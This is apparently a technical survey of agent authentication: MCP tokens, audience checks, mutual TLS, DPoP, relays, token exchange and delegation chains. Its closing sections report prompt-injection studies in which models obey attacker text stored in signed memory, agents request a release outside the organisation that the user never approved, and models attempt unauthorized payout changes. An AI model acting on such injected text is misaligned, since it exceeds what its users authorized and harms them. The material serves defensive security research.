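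Passthrough can also do harm when everyone is honest. The database may log a request as coming from Alice's assistant although the calendar server sent it, and the calendar server may be unable to distinguish between its own clients. The database may also rely on the calendar server to have checked the token, when the calendar server only forwarded it.

The specification therefore forbids an MCP server from passing on a token it received from a client. If the calendar server needs customer names for its meeting entries, it must obtain a separate token for the database. The database can then identify the calendar server as the requester and give it less access than Alice has.

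One unnamed company in Obsidian Security's study had merged the two tokens. Its MCP server gave clients a token that contained the user's name and access key for the service behind the server. An attacker who obtained that token could go straight to the service.

### Getting the right audience into the token

An audience check works only if the authorization server puts the right audience in the token, so it must know where the client will use that token. Resource indicators, an OAuth extension published in 2020 as RFC 8707, let the client specify this. The client includes the MCP server's address in a field called `resource`, both when it sends the user to log in and when it exchanges the authorization code for a token. MCP has required clients to do this since June 2025.

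The Model Context Protocol (2025) change list for that revision gives the purpose of the `resource` field as keeping malicious servers from obtaining access tokens. Suppose Alice connects her assistant to a server that Mallory runs at evil.example. An MCP server tells its clients which authorization server to use, and Mallory's server names the company's authorization server. Without a `resource` field, the assistant might receive a general token and send it to Mallory, who could use it at the database. With the field, the assistant requests a token for evil.example. The authorization server can refuse the request, and if it does issue the token, the database will reject it.

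The client chooses the value of `resource`, so the field is self-asserted, but a false value does not give the client access to a server that checks audiences. A token issued for the calendar server works at that server, regardless of why the client requested it. The authorization server must still decide whether the client and user may have a token for the server named in `resource`.

In practice the authorization server may ignore the field. Zuplo's *Token audience validation failed*, a help page from a company that sells software for managing web interfaces, warns that most authorization servers do not put the MCP server's address in the audience by default. The comparison is also literal, so a missing slash at the end of an address makes a valid token fail. Zuplo advises operators to configure the authorization server to use the address or, where that is impossible, to have the MCP server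 expect whatever identifier the authorization server does use, with a different one for each MCP server. If the calendar and the database both expected "company-tools", each would accept the other's tokens despite the audience check.

Even if T2 has the correct audience, a thief who can reach the database can use the token there directly. Preventing that requires a token tied to a key that the thief does not have.

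Clients can also send a code to the wrong server. Suppose Alice's assistant begins a login at an authorization server that Mallory controls, and Mallory's server redirects the browser to the company's server. Alice logs in there, and the assistant receives a code from the company's server. It assumes the code came from Mallory's server and sends it to Mallory to exchange for a token. The July 2026 revision says that authorization servers should include their name in the response that contains the code, and that clients must check any name they receive against the server they meant to use. Lowe repaired the Needham-Schroeder protocol in the same way, by adding the responder's name to the reply. The MCP rule is weaker because it only recommends including the name, so a client may receive a response without one.

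### Session identifiers and state handles

A server may need to keep track of a user's activity between requests. Before July 2026, an MCP server could assign each connection a session identifier, which the client sent back with each request. The newest revision removes these sessions. Instead, the server creates a handle, such as a shopping cart number, and returns it to the client, which includes it in later tool calls as an ordinary argument.

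A session identifier or handle shows the server which stored work to continue, but not who is asking, since anyone who copies or guesses it can send it. Suppose the database server saves Alice's search results under the handle h7, and Mallory learns that handle. She calls the tool with her own valid token and h7. If the server looks up results by handle alone, it returns Alice's results to Mallory.

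The guidance forbids servers from treating possession of a handle as authentication. It recommends storing results under both the user and the handle, as (Alice, h7), and taking the user from the verified token. When Mallory makes a request, the server then looks up (Mallory, h7), which does not exist. Quarkslab's medical assistant needed the same kind of fix, which was to take the patient's identity from the login instead of the model's tool call.

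Random handles are hard to guess, and the guidance recommends them, but they can still leak. Passing them as tool arguments may make leaks more likely, because the model normally writes those arguments, whereas client software handled the old session identifier in a header that the model had no need to see. Text that manipulates the model could therefore make it reveal a handle or use one that an attacker supplied. Storing results by user makes a leaked handle useless to anyone else, but it doesn't protect Alice from her own agent, which has her token and might be manipulated into opening the wrong piece of her work.

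The July revision also asks clients to identify themselves in a `clientInfo` field with every request. This is another self-asserted field, useful for statistics or for working around a known bug but not for granting access.

### What researchers have measured

Zhou and colleagues searched two indexes of internet-connected machines, FOFA and Shodan, for addresses that looked like MCP servers. They sent the protocol's opening message to all 28,715 candidates, and 7,973 answered correctly. Of these, 3,233 (40.55%) let anyone use their tools without authentication, 2,312 (29%) relied on a fixed token or key, and 2,428 (30.45%) used OAuth. Most of the open servers they examined more closely were tests or demonstrations, but one was an internal system that a company had mistakenly exposed, containing more than 5,000 records that included customers' names and addresses.

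*Exposed by Design* (2026) tested 414 internet-facing servers live and found that 380 (91.8%) lacked OAuth, compared with about 70% in Zhou and colleagues' sample. Both figures include servers that used fixed keys, so a server without OAuth was not necessarily open. A strong key can be enough for a server with a single user, but some of the keys in *Exposed by Design* were predictable or empty.

Hosting platforms can greatly affect how many servers are left open. In a small sample described in *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (2026), 35% of independently hosted servers were open, but none of those on Smithery were. Smithery puts every server it hosts behind its own OAuth login, so developers don't have to set up authentication themselves.

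The best evidence for the proxy attack comes from the 119 OAuth servers that Zhou and colleagues could test from start to finish. They watched a real client's traffic and then sent altered requests, using their own accounts. On 114 servers, an anonymous client could register any redirect address. On 72, the consent page did not show that address, so at least 67 servers must have had both faults. On those servers, Mallory could have registered her own address, and a user would have approved her client without seeing where the authorization code would go.

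These rates don't apply to MCP servers in general. The researchers tested only servers with open registration, because they could not register by hand with all the others, and they excluded many that their tools couldn't reach or that belonged to closed company systems. The study found that 81 of the 119 servers sent users to another service to log in. It didn't report how many of the 119 had a proxy in front of a service that remembers consent, which the attack in the table requires.

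Obsidian Security found open registration on only 4% of authorization servers, while Zhou and colleagues found that 46% of the MCP servers that used OAuth (1,118 of 2,428) advertised it. The two results may be consistent. If companies' older authorization servers refuse unknown clients and proxies accept those clients on the servers' behalf, a survey of MCP servers will find much more open registration than a survey of the services behind them.

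Huang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile*, examined whether MCP servers tie a permission to the caller who obtained it. Their program traced the code of 6,137 servers from each tool call to the operation it performs, such as running a command or reading a file, and looked for an authorization check in between. When the code was inconclusive, they sent test calls. In 2,846 servers (46.4%), the check was missing or the server reused an earlier approval regardless of who was calling. Once a user had authorized such a server to access her account with another service, a stranger who could reach the server could use her account too.

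That result concerns the servers' code, and the harm depends on where people run it. If only Alice's assistant can connect to a server on her laptop, the missing check may never matter. The same code on a public address would be open to anyone. The 46.4% includes both servers that never check authorization and servers that check once without keeping track of whom they checked. Only the second group makes the mistake that the guidance on handles describes.

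No published study appears to have measured how many MCP servers check a token's audience. Zhou and colleagues tested for nine flaws, but a missing audience check was not one of them. The closest evidence is a blog post. *EMA Readiness* reports a scan of the public settings of authorization servers for MCP connectors, which found none that advertised support for resource indicators. A server can support them without advertising it, as the post's author points out. Anyone with accounts on two MCP servers that share an authorization server could easily test this directly by presenting a token issued for the first to the second and seeing whether the second accepts it.

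## Binding a request to its connection, directly and through relays

The payments gate went wrong because it looked up permissions under names the sender had written. A better rule is to take both identities from connections the gate has verified, and to use the names in the message only to detect mistakes and deception.

### The corrected rule

Let s be the identity that the gate has verified for the connection on which message m arrives. Let r be the identity it has verified for the party that will carry out the action or receive the result. The gate allows m if:

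1. the policy permits (s, m.action, r); and
2. m.from, if present, equals s, and m.to, if present, equals r.

For a payment, r is the gate that would make it. For a report, r is whoever is at the delivery address.

Line 1 doesn't read the "from" and "to" fields, so a sender can't gain a permission by changing them. In line 2, these fields can only cause a refusal. The gate should still refuse a message with a false "from" field, because a log or an accounting program may read that field later. The "to" field records where the sender meant the request to go, which the connection doesn't show.

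Message 1 now fails on both lines. The research agent wrote "billing" and asked for a payment of 8,000, but the message arrived on research's connection, and research may not make payments.

Message 3 was a request to send the March report to the archive, but it contained someone else's delivery address. The gate must check who is at that address before sending anything. It can connect and compare the server's certificate with the archive's identity, which must come from the gate's own records. It is simpler to ignore the supplied address and use the one on record for the archive.

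Message 2 was billing's trial order for 5,000, which someone forwarded to the live gate. The table shows how three checks treat this order and a genuine live order that the gate has already paid. The sender check is line 1, the audience check compares the "to" field with the gate's own name, and the freshness check searches for the order in a record of completed orders.

| Order | Who presents it to the live gate | Sender check | Audience check | Freshness check |
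|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial order | Research | Refuses | Refuses | Accepts |
| Trial order | Billing, by mistake | Accepts | Refuses | Accepts |
| Live order, already paid | Research | Refuses | Accepts | Refuses |
| Live order, already paid | Billing, trying again | Accepts | Accepts | Refuses |

The sender check rejects orders from everyone except billing. If a wrong setting makes billing send its trial order to the live gate, only the audience check rejects it. The freshness check accepts the trial order because the live gate hasn't received it before. It does prevent a second payment when billing loses its connection and resends a live order. TLS normally stops an outsider from replaying recorded traffic on a new connection, but it doesn't detect when billing sends the same order twice.

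### Mutual TLS and tokens tied to a certificate

On an ordinary TLS connection, only the server proves its identity with a certificate. In mutual TLS, the client also presents a certificate and proves that it holds the matching private key by signing a record of the messages the two sides have exchanged, including the server's certificate. A hostile server therefore can't pass the proof on to another server, as it could with the early version of SSL.

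The server still has to work out which principal the certificate belongs to. *RFC 8705* (Campbell, Bradley et al.) gives OAuth authorization servers two methods. The client can register a name, and the server then accepts a certificate with that name from any certificate authority it trusts. Or the client can register the certificate itself, which then doesn't need to come from an authority. With the first method, another trusted authority could issue a certificate with the same name to someone else, so the RFC advises servers to limit the number of authorities they trust.

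With either method, each agent still needs its own key. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites a survey in which only 21.9% of organisations treated agents as independent principals, while 45.6% ran them on shared keys. The SPIFFE standard can help by checking each running program's properties and then giving it its own short-lived certificate. *AIP* (Prakash, 2026) argues that SPIFFE needs dedicated infrastructure and issues certificates too slowly for short-lived agents, but does not measure the delay.

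Mutual TLS can also protect access tokens from theft. An ordinary bearer token works for anyone who has a copy. Suppose Alice's assistant needs a token for the customer database:

1. The assistant connects to the authorization server with its certificate.
2. The authorization server issues a token that contains a hash (a short fingerprint) of that certificate.
3. The assistant connects to the database with the same certificate and presents the token.
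4. The database gets the certificate from its own TLS software, computes the hash and compares it with the one in the token.

If Mallory steals the token and connects with her own certificate, the hashes differ and the database rejects her. She can't use the assistant's certificate because she doesn't have its private key.

The token identifies Alice and her assistant, and the certificate shows only that the program presenting the token is the one that received it. The database therefore doesn't need to check who issued the certificate, or even whose name is on it. Even a program with no registered credentials can create a certificate and have its tokens tied to it.

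The method has some practical drawbacks. The client sends its token only after the TLS connection is set up, so the database can't use the token to decide whether to request a certificate. Operators may therefore put services that need certificates on a separate address. A client that renews its certificate has to get new tokens. The method suits web browsers poorly because they tend to interrupt the user with a window for choosing a certificate.

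### DPoP and the fields its proof covers

Applications that run in a browser can use DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession). *RFC 9449*, by Fett, Campbell and colleagues, describes it as a way to tie tokens to a key without relying on TLS certificates. The client signs a new proof for each request and sends it in a header, a labelled line that accompanies the request.

| Field in the proof | Content | What the server compares it with |
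|---|---|---|
| jwk | The client's public key | The key to which the token is tied |
| htm | The type of request, such as GET or POST | The type of the request it received |
| htu | The web address, without any search terms after it | The address at which the request arrived |
| iat | The time when the client made the proof | The current time |
| jti | An identifier for this proof | Identifiers it has already seen, if it keeps a record |
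| ath | A hash of the access token | The token in the request |
| nonce | A value from the server, if it supplied one | The value it supplied |

The proof contains the key that verifies it, so anyone can create a key and sign a valid proof. Fett and colleagues therefore say that a proof alone is not enough for an access decision. The authorization server links the proof to the token by recording the client's key in the token, which the client can't change.

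DPoP also limits what a dishonest server can do with the tokens it receives. If Alice's assistant sends a token and proof to the calendar server, the server can't reuse the proof at the database, because the proof contains the calendar's address. Fett and colleagues consider this more practical than audience checks, which they say many deployments have found too cumbersome. But unlike an audience check, DPoP does not stop Alice's own assistant from presenting a calendar token at the database with a new proof.

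The proof doesn't cover the body of the request or its other headers. Suppose billing orders a payment of 5,000, with the amount in the body. TLS prevents anyone from altering the request on a direct connection, but a proxy that decrypts the traffic could change the amount to 9,000, and the proof would still verify. Fett and colleagues left the body out to keep DPoP simple. They let developers add fields to the proof, so a payments system could include a hash of the body.

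With mutual TLS, in contrast, everything the client sends, including the amount, travels over the authenticated connection. Mutual TLS has the same limit once a proxy decrypts the traffic.

A DPoP proof may also have been created before the date it carries. Fett and colleagues give the example of a bank employee who prepares proofs on a work computer, dates them in the future and copies them to another machine. That machine can then use them without the key, bypassing the bank's audit controls. The server can prevent this by requiring each proof to include an unpredictable value that it supplied recently. It can also record each proof's identifier to stop the proof from being reused, but this may fail if the service runs on several machines that don't share the record.

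### Caller identity in A2A

Under the A2A specification, agents authenticate at the transport layer, in practice through TLS and HTTP headers. The caller's identity stays out of the task message, and the receiving agent must authenticate every request. Otsuka and colleagues describe A2A as leaving all identity and authorization decisions to other protocols.

An agent that follows this rule therefore takes s from the caller's credentials. How closely s is tied to the connection depends on whether those credentials are ordinary bearer tokens or are bound to a key.

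The rule covers only the caller. To establish r, a host still needs the agent identifiers in its own records.

### A genuine payment that arrives through a relay

Many requests don't reach a gate directly. A proxy may decrypt them and divide them among several servers, or a queue may hold them until a server is ready. The gate's connection then identifies only the last program to handle the request. This is a serious problem for the corrected rule, because such relays are common in large systems.

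Suppose billing sends a fourth message, a genuine order to pay 3,000 through the live gate. It sends the order over mutual TLS to a relay, which passes it to the gate over a separate mutual TLS connection. The gate correctly verifies that s is the relay. The policy doesn't let the relay make payments, and the "from" field contains "billing", so the gate refuses an order it should have accepted.

If the company gave the relay permission to pay, every agent that can send messages through the relay could make payments, including the research agent. Like Hardy's compiler, the relay would have a permission that its users lack.

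The gate could instead trust the "from" field in any message from the relay. If the relay copies that field without checking it, research can write "billing" and message 1 succeeds again.

In the notation of Lampson and colleagues, the gate has received

relay says (billing says pay 3,000)

Mutual TLS establishes the outer statement, that the relay sent this message. The gate can accept the inner statement, about who sent the order to the relay, only if there is reason to trust the relay's report of the sender or evidence that the relay could not have produced itself.

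### Identity headers that the edge strips and rewrites

A company's own proxy may already have the information the gate needs, because billing authenticated to it. A proxy that receives outside traffic for the servers behind it is called a reverse proxy, or the edge. RFC 8705 does not specify how such a proxy should pass on the client's certificate. Campbell and Bishop (2023), in *Client-Cert HTTP Header Field*, describe a standard header for this. If the relay is the company's edge, message 4 is handled as follows:

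1. Billing connects to the edge with its certificate.
2. The edge removes any client-certificate header that is already in the request.
3. The edge writes a new header containing billing's certificate.
4. The gate checks that the request came from the edge, reads the header and looks up billing's permissions.

Step 2 also has to apply to clients that present no certificate. Otherwise research could connect without one and write a header containing billing's certificate, which isn't secret. The gate must also refuse the header from anyone but a trusted proxy, or research could bypass the edge and send the header straight to the gate.

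Campbell and Bishop warn that forgetting step 2 does not "fail safe". Legitimate requests still work, so ordinary tests won't reveal the mistake. They recommend that both the edge and the servers behind it leave the feature off until an operator turns it on.

Two flaws in Traefik, a widely used reverse proxy, show how header stripping can fail. NVD's *CVE-2026-39858* (2026), from April, describes an authentication bypass in which Traefik removed forwarded headers with the usual spelling but missed versions with underscores instead of dashes. NVD's *CVE-2026-54763* (2026), from July, describes the same oversight in other parts of Traefik that removed false identity headers before writing the correct ones. Many servers treat the two spellings as the same name, so a server behind Traefik could read the attacker's value.

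The developers fixed the April flaw in version 2.11.43 and the July flaw in 2.11.51, with matching fixes for newer series. In OpenClaw's adapters, too, one repair left the same mistake elsewhere. A safer edge would compare names by the same rule as the servers behind it, or pass on only headers from an approved list.

The gate also relies on the edge to authenticate the client. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-48491* describes another Traefik flaw, which let clients reach protected services without the certificate that mutual TLS should have required. A server that relies on the edge to reject clients without certificates would let such a request through. If the server requires a client-certificate header, it would presumably still refuse the request, because the edge would have no certificate to put there.

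Identity headers suit a company that runs both the edge and the gate. They are a poor choice when another organisation runs the relay, because an edge that is compromised or run dishonestly can put any client's name in the header.

### AWS's external ID

A relay can pass on an identifier that it assigned to the requester, rather than a certificate. One example is AWS's external ID, which AWS recommends for companies that use their own access to work in many customers' accounts.

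Suppose a monitoring company reads usage data from its customers' AWS accounts. Each customer creates a role, a set of permissions that the monitoring company may use. Alice's employer gives the company the name of its role. Mallory, another customer, enters that role's name as if it were her own. When the company asks AWS for access to the role, AWS correctly identifies the company and grants access because the role allows it. The company then shows Mallory the data from Alice's employer.

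AWS correctly identifies the monitoring company as the sender, but it can't tell which customer the company is working for. To fix this, the company assigns an external ID to each customer, say "east" to Alice's employer and "west" to Mallory. Alice's employer changes its role to accept the company only when the request includes "east". When Mallory logs in, the company sends "west" with every request it makes for her, whichever role she names. If she names the role that belongs to Alice's employer, AWS refuses the request because "west" doesn't match "east".

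The external ID protects customers because the monitoring company chooses the value from its own record of who has logged in. The ID isn't a secret, and Mallory gains nothing by learning that her target's is "east". If the company let customers type in their external ID, Mallory would enter "east" and defeat the check. ServiceNow's account linking had that weakness.

The external ID that AWS receives is still only the monitoring company's assertion about its customer. It protects customers if the company is confused but not if it is dishonest, since the company could send "east" at any time. This is reasonable because Alice's employer has already chosen to trust the company with its data.

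The relay in the payments example can work the same way. It gives billing an identifier at enrolment and attaches that identifier to each message that arrives on billing's connection. The gate's policy then permits payments from "billing through the relay", without permitting the relay to make payments on its own behalf. Research can't use this permission, because the relay would attach research's identifier to any message research sent.

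### Token exchange

Where the gate shouldn't have to take the relay's word, an authorization server can vouch for both parties. RFC 8693, a 2020 standard for token exchange, lets a program trade one token for another. Suppose billing sends a token with message 4. The relay presents it to the authorization server, proves its own identity and asks for a token to use at the live gate. The new token can contain:

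- subject: billing
- actor: relay
- audience: live gate

The gate checks that the token is meant for it and that the connection belongs to the relay. It then decides whether billing may make the payment through that relay. The same arrangement works when the subject is a person, such as Alice, and the actor is her assistant.

The authorization server signs both names in the new token, whereas Microsoft's actor tokens left the user's name unsigned. The server should issue the token only after verifying evidence for both the subject and the actor.

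Researchers disagree about how much history these tokens keep. Prakash says that a token exchange leaves no record of the original chain of authorization, while Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, say that the new token records it. The standard allows both. Its actor claim can contain the previous actor's claim, which can contain the one before it. But the standard also permits a token that names only the subject, so the gate can't detect that anyone else is involved. Companies that need the record have to require the actor claim.

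Under the standard, recipients should base access decisions on the token's main claims and the current actor, and treat earlier actors as information only, even when the token has a full record of them. A company that wants to refuse tasks that passed through an untrusted agent has to add that rule itself.

Dantuluri and Sundi built a small broker that issues a new token at each hop. Each token allows no more than the one before it, expires soon and works only for the program that received it. The broker also checks every tool call. In 2,000 simulated cases, a compromised agent could perform an average of 1.5 actions through the broker, compared with all 8,100 when agents passed on one broad token. The broker took about 2.6 microseconds per decision.

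The comparison mainly shows the value of giving each agent only the permissions for its task. Dantuluri and Sundi designed the alternative to have no limits, so its result was certain from the start. They also report that the broker accepted none of 200,000 random or altered tokens, but any working authentication code would reject those. In a more informative test, an attacker who could present the victim's program identity could use a stolen token, so the scheme is only as strong as the method that identifies programs. Both researchers work for VotalAI, which sells a related product.

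Token exchange also doesn't prove that billing ordered this payment of 3,000. The relay's token shows only that the relay may act for billing. If the token allows payments up to 10,000, the relay can change the amount or make up another order before the token expires. The authorization server can reduce this risk by issuing a token for a single order, but it must then get the order's details from billing, not from the relay.

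### Signed delegation chains

A delegation chain lets billing set those limits itself. Prakash's Agent Identity Protocol (AIP) puts the chain in a token to which each agent adds a signed block. For message 4, it could contain:

1. The finance department allows billing to make payments of up to 10,000 and to delegate once. It signs this block.
2. Billing allows the relay to pay 3,000 to a named supplier within the next five minutes. It signs this block.

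The gate finds the finance department's public key, verifies both signatures and checks that billing hasn't given the relay more permission than billing itself had. It doesn't have to contact an authorization server for each request. If the relay tries to raise the amount to 9,000, the gate rejects the request, because the relay can't change billing's block and any block it adds can only narrow the permission.

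Each delegating agent must also state the purpose of the delegation. When the work is done, the last agent can add a block describing the result, but the block's signature shows only who made the claim.

Prakash implemented AIP in Rust and Python and measured how much time and data it added. A simpler token for a single hop took 0.049 milliseconds to verify in Rust and 0.189 in Python. In a chain, each delegation added 340 to 380 bytes. With five delegations, verification took 0.745 milliseconds in Rust and 0.447 in Python. In ten test runs with the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash, in which one agent delegated work to another, AIP took 2.35 milliseconds out of an average of 2,749, or 0.086%. The tests suggest that signature checks won't noticeably slow down an agent, but they all ran on one computer, so we can infer little from them about networks between organisations.

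The security results are less impressive than they sound. AIP rejected all 600 attacks, while ordinary signed tokens stopped about two thirds, but Prakash ran six attacks 100 times each, so this is little more than six tests. Ordinary tokens failed on two of the six, one that exceeded the permitted number of delegations and one that left the statement of purpose empty. Both break rules that AIP introduced and ordinary tokens don't have.

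A chain also doesn't prove who is presenting it. Prakash relies on protections in the connection, such as TLS and nonces, to stop a token from being reused before it expires. The checks he lists for a tool call cover signatures, limits and expiry, but not whether the sender is the last agent named in the chain. A gate should add that check, so that research can't use a chain that billing issued to the relay.

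The relay itself could still present the chain twice. AIP treats a budget as a limit for one token and doesn't add up what its holder has spent, so three payments of 3,000 could each pass the check. The gate needs its own record of orders to prevent this.

The gate also needs a reliable source for the first key. In AIP, an organisation can publish its agents' keys on its website, in a document signed with one of those keys. Prakash argues that this signature would expose a forged document if someone took over the site. That is true only if the gate already knows the genuine key. Otherwise, the attacker could publish a new key and sign the forged document with it.

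### When a signature is as good as a connection

If the relay's only job is to deliver billing's order, it doesn't need its own authority to pay. Billing can sign the order for the gate, and the relay can carry it unchanged. HTTP Message Signatures, standardized in 2024 as RFC 9421, support this for web requests. Billing chooses which parts of the request to sign, such as the type of request, the address, selected headers and a digest of the body, which protects the amount. The signature can also include a creation time, an expiry time and a nonce.

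This is often called an end-to-end signature, because it protects the order all the way from billing to the gate. The relay could lose or delay the order, but it couldn't alter the signed parts or invent an order. That is an advantage over identity headers when the relay belongs to another company. A signature is also stronger evidence than a past connection for queued orders and later disputes.

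The four answers to message 4 give the gate different kinds of evidence:

| Method | Whom the gate trusts to identify billing | Does it show that billing ordered this payment? |
|---|---|---|
| Identity header or assigned identifier | The relay | Only if the relay is honest |
| Token exchange | The authorization server | No, unless the token is specific to the order |
| Delegation chain | Billing, through its key | Only as precisely as billing's block describes it |
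| Message signature | Billing, through its key | Yes, if the signature covers the whole order |

A signed identity can take the place of s when all of these conditions hold:

1. The gate finds the signer's key in a record that the sender doesn't control, and only one principal holds that key.
2. The signature covers everything that affects the decision, including the action, the amount, the recipient and the time.
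3. The gate compares the recipient with its own identity and carries out each order at most once.
4. Billing's software signs only orders that billing has decided to make, and not whatever another program gives it.

The second condition is easy to miss with HTTP Message Signatures, because the standard lets the signer choose what to cover. A valid signature might protect the address but leave out the amount, as a DPoP proof does. The gate must have its own list of required parts and refuse any request whose signature doesn't cover all of them. An honest relay can also make Billing's signature fail by changing a signed part, for example by rewriting the address.

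Queues complicate the third condition. A gate that accepts only messages from the last five minutes would reject an order that had waited an hour in a queue. Billing can give the order a later expiry time, but the gate then has to keep a record of the order at least until then.

A gate can use both mutual TLS, to keep out everyone except the relay, and the signature, to identify which orders came from billing. Campbell and Bishop also point to HTTP Message Signatures as a way for a proxy to authenticate itself to the server behind it. The proxy signs the request in that case, so the signature supports the information the proxy provides about the client but isn't evidence from the client itself.

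A signature on the request doesn't protect the reply. If the research agent signs a request for a report and sends it through another company's relay, the gate can be certain that the research agent asked for it. But the report travels back through the relay, which can read it if TLS protects only the connections on either side. The gate should then treat the relay as a recipient under the policy, or encrypt the report so that only the research agent can read it.

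## What an authenticated sender does not settle

When a gate verifies both ends of a connection, it establishes who sent a request and who will receive the result. It may not establish whose permissions the request should use, or who wrote the text that led the sender to make it. Either gap can produce a confused deputy even when every name in the exchange is correct.

### Authority that travels with the request

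Even if the operating system at Tymshare had correctly identified the customer, it could still have let him overwrite the billing records, because his identity would not have shown whether the compiler was using his authority or its own.

Miller and colleagues argue that capabilities handle this better than access control lists, though the two are commonly considered equivalent. Both can record the same permissions, but only a capability travels with the request. Unix programs can already work this way. A small launcher with only the customer's permissions opens the debugging file and passes the open file to the compiler. If the customer names BILL, the launcher can't open it.

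The same idea would help the assistant that serves two calendars. User A's request would come with a capability to A's calendar, and the tool would open only the calendar that capability covers.

In the July mailing-list exchange *Confused deputy*, Karp and Miller (2026) discussed whether anyone had proved that capabilities prevent the problem. Miller suggested looking for formal proofs in two theses. He also restated the informal result from his 2003 paper that a deputy is safe from this attack if it designates things *only* by capabilities.

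Agents rarely meet that condition. A language model refers to files, people and accounts in text, and its tools look up the matching objects using the agent's permissions. Developers could limit the model to objects that came with the request, but an assistant that has to find a document nobody has mentioned needs wider access.

Capabilities can also leave it unclear which permission belongs to which part of a request. Karp and Rice (2026), in *Designating the resource with certificate capabilities*, discuss a case in which Bob has separate permissions to query and update a resource. He wants a service to use the query permission for one argument and the update permission for another, but both arguments name the same resource, so he can't specify which permission goes with which argument. Karp calls it a corner case.

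The usual objections to capabilities concern revocation, leakage and audit:

- **Revocation.** Alice can't take back a capability by removing a name from a list. Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* describes the standard answer, which is to give the recipient a forwarding program instead of the capability itself. The forwarder passes requests on until Alice switches it off. She has to set this up before she shares access.
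- **Leakage.** A program might pass its capability to someone else. Miller and Shapiro, in *Paradigm Regained*, dispute earlier proofs that capability systems cannot prevent this. They object that the proofs considered only changes to the record of who has access to what. On the web, though, a capability is often just a secret string, and a model that can read the string might repeat it to anyone. Ordinary software should therefore keep it out of the model's text.
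- **Audit.** Like any bearer token, a secret string leaves no reliable record of who used it. Alice could give each recipient a separate forwarder with its own log, but the log wouldn't reveal whether a recipient had shared the access. A company that has to account for every payment would still need to authenticate the sender.

### A valid signature on an attacker's text

Agents often store outside material, such as emails, web pages and the results of earlier tool calls. The component that stores it may be honest and properly authenticated, but the material can still come from an attacker.

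Leong (2026), in *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, tested a case in which a legitimate component signs text that an attacker wrote. In Leong's system, every legitimate component that writes to the agent's memory attaches a message authentication code to the record, and software outside the model discards any record whose code fails the check. The check rightly accepted this record, and the model then read the attacker's instruction as part of an authentic memory.

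As a second check, software outside the model required a token permitting the action before it ran certain tools. The component that signed the record could not issue these tokens. Leong ran 100 trials with each of four OpenAI models.

| Model | Attempted the action | Did the gate cover the action? | Action reached the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 100% | No | 38% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 100% | No | 100% |
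| GPT-5.1 | 100% | Yes | 0% |
| GPT-5-nano | 62% | Yes | 0% |

The gate didn't cover the action those two models attempted, so the 38% and 100% in the last column don't mean that either model defeated it. The 38% also doesn't mean that the gate stopped the other 62%. The result shows that authenticating a record doesn't make its instructions safe to follow, and that a gate protects only the actions assigned to it.

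These figures can't be used to predict how newer models would behave. All four models came from one company, and Leong reached them through an institution's gateway, which gave a model's name but no proof of which version had answered. In a related test, GPT-4.1 carried out a similar attack in 16 of 74 trials on one version of the provider's system and in 1 of 126 on another. Results also vary with wording, as Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted most of Leong's attacks but complied in 69.3% of trials when the instruction was the third item in a dull list of tasks.

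Some newer models did act on stored text in Leong's other tests. Ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, found a casual request in memory to delete a directory of old scratch files. The request claimed no special authority, and the system prompt did not forbid deletion. Each model complied in at least 71 of 150 trials. As Leong points out, carrying out a polite request under those conditions does not in itself violate a policy, but it shows that an attacker may not need to impersonate anyone important.

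Leong's results also need more checking. An October 2026 revision withdraws several of the original paper's main interpretations and comes without code or data. Leong reports that no one else has replicated the numbers.

### A known agent that asks for too much

An authenticated agent can also mislead another agent directly. Boots (2026), in *Agent-to-Agent Synthetic Social Engineering on the Web*, set up fictional tasks in which agents prepared a briefing together. The software verified every agent's identity and kept its own record of what the user had allowed. In one experiment, an agent agreed to prepare a brief and have it checked. A hostile partner then asked for the brief to be released outside the organisation, which the user had not approved.

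Boots compared two versions of the partner's message. Both followed the same agreement and made the same request, but only one cited the agreement as a reason to go ahead. The agent asked for the unauthorized release in 26 of 60 trials without that reason and in 58 of 60 with it. Its factual conclusions were correct in both versions, so checking the brief's accuracy would not have revealed the problem.

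In another experiment, showing the agent where each report and claim had come from raised unauthorized requests from 47.5% to 76.25%. Boots does not establish why. All the trials used Qwen3-4B, a small model, and larger models might make better use of the same information.

Code can enforce a rule about where requests come from, but a crude rule blocks useful work. In a separate test by Leong, attacks succeeded 18.5% of the time without a defence and never succeeded when software blocked restricted actions based on the request's labelled source. The same rule also blocked every harmless request for a restricted action that came from a user or a tool.

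### Permission to use a tool, but not for every call

In *CoreBreak*, attackers forged tool calls, but a call that really comes from the model can be just as harmful if hostile text has influenced it. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) examines what popular agent software does with such a call. A "capability gate" in this study controls which tools the model may use. Unlike a capability in Hardy's sense, it doesn't carry permission for a particular account or file.

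Mellafe Zuvic read fixed revisions of the public code for LangChain and LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit. All of them limited the available tools, but by default none checked the values in each call against a policy before running it. LangChain, for example, found the tool by name and usually checked that the arguments had the right form, but an attacker's account number can pass that check. Stripe's toolkit also relied on a restricted key, but within that key's limits it forwarded the amount and customer the model supplied.

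Mellafe Zuvic tested LangChain by giving it a prepared tool call that changed a merchant's payout account to an attacker's. LangChain ran the call against a mock payment system, and LlamaIndex did the same in a companion test. These tests show what the software does with a bad call but not how often a model would produce one. In Mellafe Zuvic's separate tests of 27 models, cheaper models attempted unauthorized actions in an average of 60.3% of trials and flagship models in 18.9%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview attempted none.

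These findings concern default settings, and developers can add their own checks. LangChain, for example, has an optional component for human approval. Mellafe Zuvic did not examine the code on Stripe's remote server and does not claim that the defaults are themselves vulnerabilities. A framework's makers can't know which payout accounts a company has approved, but they could have the framework block a payment tool until the developer supplies a policy.

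Mellafe Zuvic's own control, ScopeGate, applies these rules to each call:

1. The tool must be on the operator's list.
2. Restricted arguments, such as the payout account, must have approved values.
3. The amount must be a real number between zero and a set limit.
4. Where required, the call must have a key that lets the service recognise a repeat.
5. Any error leads to a refusal.

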